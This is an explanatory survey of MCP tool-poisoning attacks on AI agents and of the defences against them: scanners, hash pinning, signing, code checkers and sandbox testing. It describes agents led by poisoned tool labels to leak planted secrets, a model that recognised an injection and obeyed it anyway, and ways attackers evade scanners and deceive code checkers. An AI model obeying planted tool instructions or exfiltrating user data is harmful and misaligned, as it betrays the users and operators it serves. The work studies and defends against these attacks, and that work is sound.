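*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 and let the agents' tool calls run. Each agent had a legitimate server, with tools for reading files and sending web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned labels. The researchers planted a secret in a file and set up a web server, standing in for the attacker's, to record any data it received. They tested every model with 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups. Eleven setups used frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, and the other used OpenAI's interface without a framework.

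Overall, 22.9 percent of the attacks succeeded, but the models differed enormously.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
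| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The newest Claude models resist these attacks far better than the models of 2025 did. Opus 4.8 refused in 223 of its runs and cited the poisoned description. But in 4 of Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model called the text a prompt injection (an instruction planted in outside material) and then obeyed it anyway. Li and Gao had noticed the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

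A low rate can also mean that a model is bad at using tools. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9 percent of the MCPTox attacks but only 3.6 percent of these, which required it to carry out the attack with real tools. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often the models completed their tasks without an attack, so we can't tell whether a model with a low rate resisted the attacks or failed to carry them out. The refusals make incompetence an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.8.

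The attacks counted as successful varied widely in severity. The secret reached the recording server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, or about 3 percent of all valid runs. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In most of the rest, the agent either called a dummy tool on the malicious server, which sent nothing on, or read the secret file and went no further. A real attacker's tools would have sent the data, so 3 percent underestimates the danger, while the 22.9 percent success rate includes many attacks that were only partly completed.

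Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This still seems to hold for Mistral, whose Large 3 did twice as badly as Large 2. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones are less vulnerable, so greater ability doesn't make a model obey poisoned labels if its developer trains it not to.

All of these scenarios come from published techniques, and some models may have been trained on similar ones. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not adapt the wording to each model, as the MCP-ITP system does. Fable 5's 0.4 percent failure rate is therefore for known, fixed attacks, and an attacker who kept rewriting a description could probably succeed more often.

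The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve setups had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, and none checked descriptions for malicious text. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. Five other frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the two tools, but the test program merged the tool lists beforehand and kept the malicious version. These five might therefore do better in ordinary use than they did in the test.

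### Whether anyone has to fix it

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the host should protect users from changed labels by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most popular framework in the study, said its library was supposed to pass on information exactly as the server supplied it. Microsoft argued that an attacker must already control a server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework tells users to connect only to servers they trust.

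Microsoft's argument is partly convincing for a server that runs on the user's own machine. Unless it is confined, such a server can read a private key like any other program, without getting a model to fetch it. Poisoning adds to what the attacker can do when the server is remote, when the user has confined it, or when the data is in a mailbox that only another server can open. It also lets a malicious server pass a review of its code. And trusting a server at installation doesn't protect the user if a tool's description changes a month later or the server changes hands. Li and Gao found 212 listed servers whose owners' GitHub accounts no longer existed, so anyone could register the old name and publish under it.

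### What each defence misses

The table gives the best that each defence can do against each variant.

| Defence | Instruction in a description | Instruction about another tool | Label changed later | Code changed | Same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the full text | Works if the user reads it | Works if the user reads it | Works if the host asks again | Misses | Misses |
| Scanning for suspicious wording | Catches some | Catches some | Catches some | Misses | Misses |
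| Separating tool text from instructions | Works if the model respects it | Works if the model respects it | Works if the model respects it | Misses | Misses |
| Requiring unique names | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Pinning a hash of the label | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Signing releases | Misses | Misses | Catches outsiders | Catches outsiders | Misses |

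Invariant Labs recommends that hosts show users everything the model reads. This would have exposed the addition tool to anyone who read its description to the end, but few people will do that for every tool, especially if they have dozens. What appears on screen can also differ from what the model receives, because some characters are invisible. Rashidi tried eight ways of planting text in a label or an error message. All eight delivered the text to the model, and in one case the user couldn't see it. These tests don't show that models act on such text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, none of the 209 runs with text hidden by special characters produced a successful attack.

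The host would also have to show each call's arguments in full, since an instruction about another server's tool causes harm by changing them. Li and Gao report that three of their four hosts collapsed these details by default, so a user would see that an email had gone out but not to whom. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked such calls with a message that it could not respond, but in some cases it displayed the message and made the call anyway.

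**Scanning for suspicious wording.** A scanner checks each description for signs of an attack, such as commands to the model or encoded text. Shaikh and Montaruli built one from three simple checks. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2 percent). All 20 rejections came from the check for commands. Some of the missed attacks put their instructions outside the description, for example in a tool's result, and others used wording the checks didn't cover.

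Such a scanner would be tiresome to use because poisoned tools are rare. If 10 tools in 10,000 were poisoned and the scanner performed as it did in this test, it would catch 4 or 5 of them and raise about 720 false alarms. Six of the nine false alarms in the test came from descriptions that recommended another tool on the same server, which is useful advice but looks like an attack.

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, report better figures for a small company's own scanner, which caught all 20 poisoned samples and flagged none of 42 real tools. However, they planted the samples for the test, and 42 tools are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless tools would still pass 42 in a row about one time in nine. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that a plain-language instruction with no web address or obvious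 mention of a secret could get past the scanner.

Attackers can also test their wording against a scanner before publishing it. The rewritten descriptions from *MCP-ITP* cut one scanner's detection rate from 17.2 to 1.0 percent when the scanner ran on o1-mini, and another's from 77.4 to 31.4 percent. The scanners caught more when they used stronger models, so one built on a current model might do considerably better.

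**Separating tool text from instructions.** Shaikh and Montaruli propose that MCP mark each piece of text as either description or instruction, so that clients can treat the two differently. But a good description contains instructions. The share-price tool's tip about end dates, for example, tells the model what to do. A malicious server could also mark its instructions as description. A rule about scope looks more workable, where a tool's text may guide the use of that tool but not the use of other servers' tools or the user's files. The host would have to enforce this by controlling which data flows into which call, because a model that reads the text of several tools can always confuse one with another.

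A host can refuse duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI does, or attach the server's identity to every call and check it when the call runs. Refusing duplicates is simpler, but it also blocks two honest servers whose tools happen to share a name. Neither measure stops a malicious tool that has a unique name.

**Pinning a hash of the label.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one. When the user approves a tool, the client stores

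h₀ = H(name, description, schema),

and it computes the hash again each time the server sends its list. If the new value differs from h₀, the client blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again. This would stop Microsoft's invoice scenario at the moment the description changed. It would do nothing about the addition tool, which was malicious from the start. As Alfred and Bob say of their own system, a tool that is already poisoned at the first check goes on record as good.

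The hash protects only the fields that go into it. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest including the description and schema. If the hash omits the annotations, a server could switch a tool's hint to read-only without changing the hash, and some clients would stop asking for confirmation. Another reason to include the annotations is that instructions placed there succeeded in 24.3 percent of the study's runs.

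Most warnings about changed tools would come from honest changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. At that rate, a user with 50 tools would eventually get about 16 requests to approve a modified tool, and might well stop reading them. It is unclear how quickly the requests would come. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that in an 89-day study of the official registry, only 8.6 percent of servers ever had their descriptions rewritten. But that figure covers descriptions of the servers, not of their individual tools, and *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the registry keeps no versions of the tools' labels. According to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), nobody has yet measured how often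 clients would need to recheck live tools.

A hash of the label can't detect a change like the one in `postmark-mcp`, where the label stayed the same. To detect such a change, the client would have to pin the code. For a package on the user's own machine, this means installing one exact version and checking its hash. But Li and Gao point out that a common way of starting MCP servers downloads the latest version from npm each time. With a remote server, the client never receives the code, so it can't hash it.

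Version numbers don't reliably show whether a tool's behaviour has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test requests to tools on 16 servers and compared the answers with earlier ones. Seven tools' behaviour changed, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Such changes aren't necessarily suspicious, since one of the seven tools reports current conditions and should give new answers.

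**Signing releases.** A publisher can digitally sign a release to prove that it comes from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. This would help against stolen or abandoned accounts. Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally included in public configuration examples, five of them still valid. Someone who used one to alter a server's code could not sign the result, as long as the developer kept the signing key elsewhere.

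A signature doesn't protect users from a malicious publisher. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the clean and malicious versions with the same key, and every check would have passed. A client would have detected the impersonation only if it required Postmark's own key. That client would have rejected every version of the server on npm, because Postmark had not yet published its MCP server there.

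## Inferring a tool's effects from its source code

A person or program can work out a tool's effects by reading its source code, if it is available, without relying on the tool's name or description. Pinning a hash or checking a signature can confirm only that the code is the version somebody approved. Computer scientists have automated this kind of code reading since the 1980s. Recent checkers for agents' tools also use a language model to compare the code with the description.

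### Effects in programming languages and phone apps

In *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988), John Lucassen and David Gifford extended the *types* that many programming languages attach to functions. An ordinary type records what a function takes and returns, such as a user ID and a profile. Their *effect system* also records which regions of memory the function may read, write or allocate. If one extends the idea to databases, the type of the profile lookup could be

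query_user_profile : user ID → profile ! {read users, write users}

with the effects listed after the exclamation mark. The compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, derives this list from the code. A function's effects include those of every function it calls, so a write buried several calls deep still appears in the type at the top. Lucassen and Gifford wanted to find out which parts of a program could safely run at the same time. Claude Code uses the read-only hint for the same purpose, but it relies on the server's declaration, whereas their compiler worked the effects out for itself.

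*Purity analysis* looks for effects in languages whose types don't record them. In Alexandru Sălcianu and Martin Rinard's 2005 analysis for Java, a method is pure if it changes no object that existed before the call. Like the naming rules of Høst and Østvold, this definition concerns memory inside the program. To detect a deleted file or a sent email, an analyser also needs a list of the library functions that delete files or send email. Python and JavaScript, two common languages for MCP servers, have no built-in effect types, so checkers for MCP tools also depend on such lists.

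Wu, Li and Liu (2026) trace the method in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* to two earlier projects that compared Android apps' plain-language descriptions with their code. (A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.) In 2013, a system called WHYPER searched an app's description for sentences explaining why the app requested permissions, such as access to the address book. In 2014, another team grouped apps by the topics of their descriptions and looked for apps that used different system functions from the rest of their group. This method can flag a weather app that sends text messages, but it misses undisclosed practices that most weather apps share.

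The Android projects checked descriptions written for people. Shi and colleagues point out that a person can sometimes use experience and common sense to make up for a poor description, while an agent plans directly from it.

### Why no analysis can decide every case

No program can read any tool's code and always determine correctly whether a call could delete a file. A tool could run a program P, which itself deletes nothing, and delete a file once P finishes. The analyser would then have to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

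An analyser therefore has to make mistakes in at least one direction or leave some cases undecided. An *over-approximation* Ψ⁺ contains every effect the code can have and perhaps some that it can't. An *under-approximation* Ψ⁻ contains only real effects but may miss some:

Ψ⁻ ⊆ Ψ_act ⊆ Ψ⁺.

If everything in Ψ⁺ is on the label, the tool has no undeclared effects. If anything in Ψ⁻ is missing from the label, the tool has at least one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose the profile lookup contained a line that deleted all users if the ID was empty, but another part of the program rejected empty IDs first. A cautious analyser would include the deletion in Ψ⁺ and raise a false alarm. A trial run with customer 4711 would leave the deletion out of Ψ⁻, but it would also do so for a tool that really could delete all users.

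*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes an analyser that over-approximates the effects of a skill's scripts. It proves that if all the effects the analyser computes for each script are declared, no run on any input can have an undeclared effect. This guarantee restricts which scripts can pass, because some constructs, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, determine what to execute only at run time. The analyser must treat such a construct as able to do anything, so a script that can reach one passes only if its declared effects cover everything.

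These methods address only the part of Shi and colleagues' definition that concerns effects. The other part requires the tool to do what its description says, and deciding whether some code "converts a local PDF file" requires understanding English. The newer checkers use a language model for this, so they can't guarantee that they will catch every mismatch or that every mismatch they report is real.

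### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues published DCIChecker in June 2026. It applies their definition to MCP servers written in Python, and it doesn't run the tools.

It first finds where a server registers its tools by looking for four common patterns, such as the line that the official Python kit puts above a function. It then collects each tool's name, schema, description and *entry function*, the one that runs when an agent calls the tool. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that general-purpose analysers can identify where outside requests enter a typical web application, but often miss the entry points of MCP tools because servers register them in so many ways.

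DCIChecker then follows calls from the entry function to other functions in the same project, down to a depth of three, and gathers their code into a bundle. Shi and colleagues chose this depth after examining 9,975 tools. In about 85 percent of them, the chain of local calls ended within two layers. Of the calls at the third layer, only 4.7 percent led to further functions in the project.

This limit is sensible for honest code, but an attacker who knows about it can put a deletion in the fourth layer. The bundle also leaves out the code of outside libraries, which received 43 percent of the calls at the third layer. DCIChecker doesn't look inside libraries on a list it treats as harmless, including `pickle`, which can run arbitrary code hidden in the data it loads. The bundle would still include a tool's call to `pickle`, but the model would have to recognise the danger on its own.

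The third step extracts sensitive operations, such as network requests, reads of environment variables (where servers often keep passwords), and commands that start other programs. DCIChecker found 7,562 of these in 4,479 tools, nearly half of them network requests. It keeps fixed arguments, such as web addresses, but replaces any computed at run time with a placeholder. The model's input can therefore show that a tool uploads a file without showing the destination.

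DCIChecker next gives the label and the bundle to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two separate prompts. One tells the model that it specializes in finding labels that agree with their code, and the other that it specializes in finding labels that don't. Both prompts include the same seven types of mismatch. Shi and colleagues use opposite prompts because models tend to go along with the framing of a question.

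If the two answers differ, even only on the type of mismatch, the model gets a third prompt to arbitrate. It is told to study the label and code before considering the two arguments, then decide whether the alleged mismatch is real and whether it is "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick".

For `query_user_profile`, the model would probably accept the label under the first prompt, because the tool does retrieve a profile, but flag the update of `last_access` under the second. The arbitrating model would then have to decide whether changing an access time matters. The researchers have no general answer, so the verdict depends on what that model treats as trivial.

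### How accurate it is

The researchers tested DCIChecker on 400 real tools. Two researchers checked each tool by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 197 mismatches. *Precision* is the share of flagged tools that really have a mismatch, and *recall* is the share of all mismatches that the checker flags.

| Prompts used | Mismatches found, of 197 | False alarms, of 203 sound tools | Precision | Recall |
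|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 93 | 4 | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Disagreement only | 197 | 53 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 | 96.0% | 97.5% |

With the same code and definitions, the model flagged all 197 mismatches when the question asked it to look for disagreement, but overlooked more than half of them when the question asked it to look for agreement. Arbitration, which 153 of the 400 tools needed, removed most of the false alarms but also caused all five of the final misses.

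On 560 synthetic examples, the full method reached 98.5 percent precision and 93.9 percent recall. It found nearly every example of six of the types, but only 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions. People might well disagree about these too, because there is no clear cutoff for when a description is too vague.

The 97.5 percent recall on real tools is too high as an estimate for MCP tools in general, because all five misses were among the tools DCIChecker had passed, and the test set underrepresents those tools. The researchers tested 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full collection it flagged 1,907 and passed 15,123. Each flagged tool in the test therefore represents about 10 tools in the collection, while each passed tool represents about 76.

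Shi and colleagues don't correct for this. The following is a new calculation from their counts, not a result of their paper. Of the flagged tools, 192 in 200 had a real mismatch, and of the passed tools, 5 in 200 did. Applied to the full collection, these rates give

recall ≈ (1,907 × 0.96) / (1,907 × 0.96 + 15,123 × 0.025) ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 5 misses in 200. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5.7 percent, which puts the recall between roughly 68 and 94 percent. The 96 percent precision doesn't need this correction because it concerns only flagged tools.

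The same reweighting shows why arbitration is useful. At least 45 of the 53 false alarms from the disagreement prompt must have been among the 200 passed tools, since the flagged group contained only 8 sound tools. In the full collection, that prompt alone would raise at least 3,400 false alarms, compared with about 76 for the full method and an estimated 2,200 real mismatches.

The hand-checking may also have been biased toward agreeing with DCIChecker. Shi and colleagues don't report hiding its verdicts from the reviewers, and a reviewer who has just read a plausible explanation may be inclined to accept it.

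### Other scanners on the same tools

Shi and colleagues ran five other programs on the same mismatches. One was their reconstruction of MCPDiff, an earlier checker by Li and colleagues. The others were Agent Scan and MCP-Shield, which are security scanners for MCP, and Bandit and Semgrep, which check ordinary code for dangerous patterns.

| Program | Synthetic mismatches found, of 280 | Real mismatches found, of 197 |
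|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 263 | 192 |
| MCPDiff (reconstructed) | 112 | 90 |
| Agent Scan | 69 | 50 |
| Bandit | 58 | 34 |
| MCP-Shield | 8 | 21 |
| Semgrep | 12 | 5 |

The synthetic column is the fairer comparison, because DCIChecker had selected almost all of the real mismatches. But the researchers created the synthetic examples using DCIChecker's definition of a mismatch, and the security scanners have a different purpose. Bandit found 31 of the 40 synthetic data leaks, probably because it flags risky operations such as network requests. It doesn't compare code with descriptions, so it would presumably also flag a transfer that the description disclosed. Shi and colleagues don't report false-alarm figures for these scanners, so the table shows only that security scanners are a poor substitute for checking descriptions against code.

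### How common mismatches are

Of the 19,200 tools in the collection, 17,030 had descriptions. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of these, or 11.2 percent of the tools with descriptions and 9.9 percent of all tools. Correcting for missed cases raises the share among tools with descriptions to about 13 percent, with a plausible range of 11.5 to 16 percent.

Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35 percent) had at least one flagged tool, and 8 percent of servers accounted for 60 percent of the mismatches. On servers with several flagged tools, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers carry the same habits and templates from one tool to the next. Someone who finds one mismatch on a server therefore has good reason to check the other tools.

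Most of these mismatches concern what the tool is for, with overclaimed functions alone making up 35.4 percent. Undeclared effects make up 24.8 percent, or about 470 tools (2.8 percent of the tools with descriptions). This figure is the most relevant to hidden changes, but it is probably too low. Shi and colleagues counted each tool under one primary type, so a tool like the one that places orders without the promised confirmation may count only as an overclaim. The figure also excludes mismatches DCIChecker missed.

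In February 2026, Li and colleagues reported substantial mismatches between code and documentation in about 13 percent of the 10,240 servers they examined. Their program, MCPDiff, starts from every function that no other function in the project calls and follows the calls from there. A model lists the features of this code and, separately, those described in the project's README (its introductory page) and manifest. MCPDiff then measures what share of the code's features have a counterpart in the documents. It rated 1,079 servers a partial match, with 40 to 80 percent of features covered, and 314 a rare match, with less than 40 percent.

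MCPDiff's 13 percent is a share of servers, and its resemblance to DCIChecker's 11 or 13 percent, which is a share of tools, is a coincidence. Shi and colleagues' study found at least one flagged tool in 35 percent of servers, but that figure isn't comparable either, because it counts a server with one bad label among twenty tools, which MCPDiff would probably rate a good match. MCPDiff also ignores overclaims, the most common type of mismatch in the other study.

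The choice of documents matters even more, because an agent normally receives a tool's label and never sees the README. Li and colleagues' examples include `longport-mcp`, a server for a stockbroker's services, whose documentation omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. These functions could surprise a person who installs the server after reading the documentation, but if the server offers them as tools, the agent sees their names in its list. Conversely, a README can explain an effect that the label leaves out. MCPDiff also starts from functions that may not belong to any tool, such as test code.

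The share of fully matching servers fell from 53 percent among projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29 percent among those with 1,000 to 9,999. This may be because popular projects have more features than their READMEs list. Li and colleagues don't report checking MCPDiff's ratings against human judgement, so its error rates are unknown.

### Skills and the effect of the definition

Skill descriptions can also misstate what the code does, and several groups have studied this problem. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 4,556 skills that contain code. Their program, SkillScope, finds operations in eleven security-related categories, traces how data passes between those operations, and has a model judge whether the skill's description covers them. One skill's description mentioned only reading files and running a fixed analysis, but its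 code also read a secret key and sent it to an outside address.

People reviewed all 4,556 skills without seeing each other's verdicts, so SkillScope's recall of 96.5 percent needs no reweighting. Its precision was 84.8 percent. The reviewers confirmed a mismatch in 9.4 percent of skills. In another 24.3 percent, which He and colleagues don't count as mismatches, the code was more specific than the description but stayed within its scope. For example, a skill that promises a report might save it to a particular folder.

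Wu and colleagues used a much broader definition and found deviations in 80 percent of 49,943 skills. They checked each skill against a list of 29 capabilities and counted a deviation if it had a capability it did not declare, such as reading files, or declared one it never used, such as network access. An automated classifier attributed 81 percent of the deviations it could label to oversight and 19 percent to malice. The share attributed to malice was 56 percent for undeclared uses of credentials and 10 percent for undeclared uses of files. Nobody checked these judgements of intent by hand, so they are best used to decide which deviations to inspect first.

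Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, also count contradictions between two documents in the same skill, such as different version numbers for the same library. They found at least one inconsistency in 67 percent of 488 skills from GitHub and 64 percent of 87 skills that experts wrote for a benchmark.

| Study | Sample | What counts as a mismatch | Share |
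|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 17,030 MCP tools | A different function from the label's, or an undeclared effect | 11% |
| Li and colleagues | 10,240 MCP servers | Less than 80% of the code's features in the documents | 13% |
| He and colleagues | 4,556 skills | Security-related behaviour outside the described scope | 9% |
| Fan and colleagues | 488 GitHub skills | Contradictions among files, or unkept promises | 67% |
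| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 skills | Any undeclared or unused capability | 80% |

Although the samples differ, much of the range in these rates comes from how each rate is defined. Anyone who quotes one should therefore also give its definition.

Accuracy figures also depend on how a mismatch is defined. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 633 skills, 319 of them inconsistent. An adapted version of SkillScope found only 7 of the 319. SkillScope looks for undeclared security-related behaviour, but only 41 of the benchmark's 442 mismatches were undeclared behaviours of any kind. The rest were promised behaviours missing from the code or statements that the code contradicted.

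Meng and colleagues' checker found 89 percent of the inconsistent skills, with 87 percent precision. It compares each skill's declared behaviour with its implementation and vice versa, and reports that something is missing from one only after searching all of it. When the researchers removed this requirement, false reports rose from 278 to 5,039. Even with the requirement, the checker correctly located only 58 percent of the individual mismatches, so it is much better at identifying suspect skills than at showing developers what to fix.

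Some mismatches also matter more than others. Fan and colleagues repaired one inconsistency in each of 49 tasks and compared three models' results before and after. The average score rose by 0.136 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which often detected the problem and worked around it. An agent can do this with a skill because it can usually read the skill's files and see errors as they occur. It is much less likely to detect a problem when an MCP tool returns the right answer but silently changes something else. Fan and colleagues also left out most undeclared capabilities, so their results provide little evidence about hidden effects.

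### Reading code without comparing it to the label

A checker can also ignore a tool's label and classify what its code does. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for tools from the official MCP registry. They count a tool as *destructive*, in the word's wider sense, if at least one possible call would permanently erase or replace data, send a message, transfer money or run whatever command the caller supplies.

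One study first used fixed rules that looked for signs of destructive actions in verbs, hints, descriptions and confirmation code. In 40 projects whose tools the study listed in full, these rules missed 83 percent of the destructive tools. Two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, then labelled 366 tools with access to the whole project, and agreed on 89 percent of them. Two people independently labelled 60 of the tools and were sure about 56. Their labels matched the models' final label for 51 of these, and in the other five the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless.

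This is encouraging, because needless caution is usually the safer mistake. The sample was small, though, and human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reports errors in effect labels that Kovalenko and Redchych assigned by hand, and it determined most effects by running the functions instead.

Other analysers also check combinations of tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents a security scanner that examined 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers. Of its 27,123 reports, 31 percent concerned chains of tools, in which one tool passes something dangerous to another through a file or the conversation. Each tool in such a chain can have an accurate label, so checking labels one at a time would miss the problem.

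Cisco's free MCP Scanner now compares a tool's code with its documentation. It traces the tool's arguments through the code to see whether they reach operations such as network requests, and a model judges whether the documentation accounts for those operations. Cisco writes that this would have exposed the hidden copies in `postmark-mcp`. That is plausible, since the attacker's address was written out in the code, but Cisco gives no accuracy figures. DCIChecker could not have judged that tool, because the tool is written in JavaScript and has no description.

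Source-code analysers can miss dangerous tools written in languages they parse poorly. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), an analyser detected both of the deliberately vulnerable Python servers in a test collection but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't parse their code properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven.

### When the code is missing or misleading

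All of these methods require the source code. In the registry snapshot that Trofimov and Novikov used, about half of the servers were available at an internet address, where the operator runs the code and the user receives only the results. Some operators publish their code, but a user can't confirm that the server runs the published version.

Without the source code, a checker can only examine the tool's name and description. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tests how well this works for one risk, that a tool will pass malicious instructions from an outside source to the model. On 97 tools, predictions from the descriptions agreed with judgements based on the code 69.8 percent of the time on average. Many of the errors occurred because the code reduced the outside text to something harmless, such as a count or a status code, and the description didn't mention this. The approach is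 unlikely to work well for undeclared effects, because the description omits the information the checker needs.

Even complete source code may not determine what a tool does. The effects of `execute_sql` depend on the command it receives. Other tools load extensions listed in a settings file, or download a script and run it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis misses disguised payloads and code that selects its functions at run time. A cautious analyser can flag all such code as capable of anything, but many accurately described tools would then fail the check.

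A model reading a tool's source code can also be misled, much as an agent can be by the tool's name and description, because an attacker writes the function names and comments too. A function that uploads private files could be named `refresh_cache` and have a comment saying that it only updates local data. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) finds that misleading names in code can lead models to give wrong answers with high confidence, and warns that malware writers could exploit this. A checker could replace all names with random ones and see whether the verdict changes, though it would also lose the help that accurate names provide. Shi and colleagues did not test DCIChecker on code written to deceive it.

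Wu and colleagues try to limit the problem by letting fixed rules override the model. If the rules find a highly suspicious pattern, such as code that downloads a file and then executes it, the system flags the skill even if the model considers it safe. In one real case, the rules flagged a skill that the model had judged safe. It contained a disguised program that would have given an attacker remote control of the machine.

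The combined system caught 28 of 44 real malicious skills, while the same model reading the files on its own caught 14. Of 360 attacks that the researchers had generated with published methods, the combined system caught about 96 percent. Tests on constructed attacks may therefore considerably overstate how reliable such checkers are against real attackers.

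## Running a tool in a sandbox to see what it does

Code that hides its purpose from a reader still has to open a connection or change some data to have an effect. A tester can therefore run the tool in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't affect real systems, and record what it does. This works for any programming language and doesn't require the source code, as long as the tester has a copy of the program and can get it to start. But each run covers only one call under one set of conditions, so it can miss an effect that depends on a different argument or a different day.

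### Testing the profile lookup

The steps below show a complete test of `query_user_profile`, a small tool that makes a hidden update to `last_access`. They combine practices from several published systems.

1. The tester installs the server on a disposable virtual machine, with a copy of the company's database structure but invented customers. The machine can't reach the internet, and a small recording program answers its outgoing requests.
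2. The tester plants marked data: a unique email address for each customer, a fake private key in the usual folder and a fake password in the server's settings. If one of these strings turns up in a result or an outgoing request, the tester knows where it came from.
3. The tester starts the server, waits for it to settle and takes a snapshot of all files and database rows. Changes that the server makes while starting need a separate comparison.
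4. The tester sends `tools/call` requests directly, without a model. The arguments include 4711, another customer's ID, an ID that doesn't exist, an empty text and a fragment of SQL. Calling 4711 twice in a row also tests whether the call is idempotent.
5. During each call, a tracing program records which files the server opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. The database logs the commands it receives, because the operating system sees only data going to the database and can't tell which row will change.
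6. The tester takes a second snapshot, compares it with the first and restores the machine before trying the next input.
7. The tester compares the observed effects with the label.

For customer 4711, the comparison might look like this:

| Item | Before the call | After the call | On the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | Marked values | Unchanged | Yes, as data to read |
| `last_access` | 2 November, 09:14 | 5 December, 14:02 | No |
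| All other rows and files | As planted | Unchanged | – |
| Outgoing connections | – | To the database only | Yes |

The test showed a change, though the tool's label mentions none. The tester should also leave the server idle for the same length of time and compare snapshots again, in case a background job, rather than the tool, updated the column.

Neither the trace nor the snapshots would be enough alone. If a tool writes a temporary file, uploads it and deletes it, the two snapshots are identical. A sent email may leave no local change either. The trace would show both, but it can run to thousands of lines, most of them about the server loading its own libraries.

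### Systems that run the real code

Researchers have built several such systems since 2025. The ones in the table all run the actual servers, skills or test programs, but some block dangerous steps or replace outside services with stand-ins.

| System | Harmful samples caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Connor (MCP servers) | 122 of 134 | 2 of 130 |
| SandScope (test programs, half of them MCP servers) | 16 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
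| mcp-sec-audit (MCP servers) | 9 of 9 | No harmless servers tested |
| SkillDetonate (skills) | 435 of 450 | 3 of 150 |
| Runtime Skill Audit (skills) | 44 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system (skills) | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

SkillDetonate, from *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gives the clearest evidence for using marked data. When a skill tries to read a sensitive file, the sandbox returns a marker instead of the secret. If a process reads marked data, the system also marks everything it writes afterward, so encrypting the data doesn't hide it. Without this tracking, SkillDetonate still caught about 96 percent of the malicious skills, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2 to 16 percent, because many harmless skills also open sensitive files or use the network. The 450 malicious samples are 150 skills in three versions each, two of them disguised, so they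 are less varied than 450 separate skills would be.

*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Connor, which detects malicious servers by comparing what each tool does with the purpose in its description. A model calls the tools in a simulated host, Connor records which functions run, and a second model summarises the code of those functions. Without the summaries, Connor caught only 28.4 percent of the malicious servers, because it had little information beyond each tool's inputs and outputs. Connor is therefore closer to code analysis guided by execution than to the procedure above, which observes files and connections directly.

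The researchers also ran Connor on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces. It raised nine alerts, and two were correct. One was for a PDF reader that opened a remote-control connection to an attacker, and the other was for a to-do list that searched for cryptocurrency wallets and sent out any it found. The false-alarm rate, seven in about 1,670 harmless servers, was lower than in the laboratory test, but malicious servers were so rare that most alerts were still wrong.

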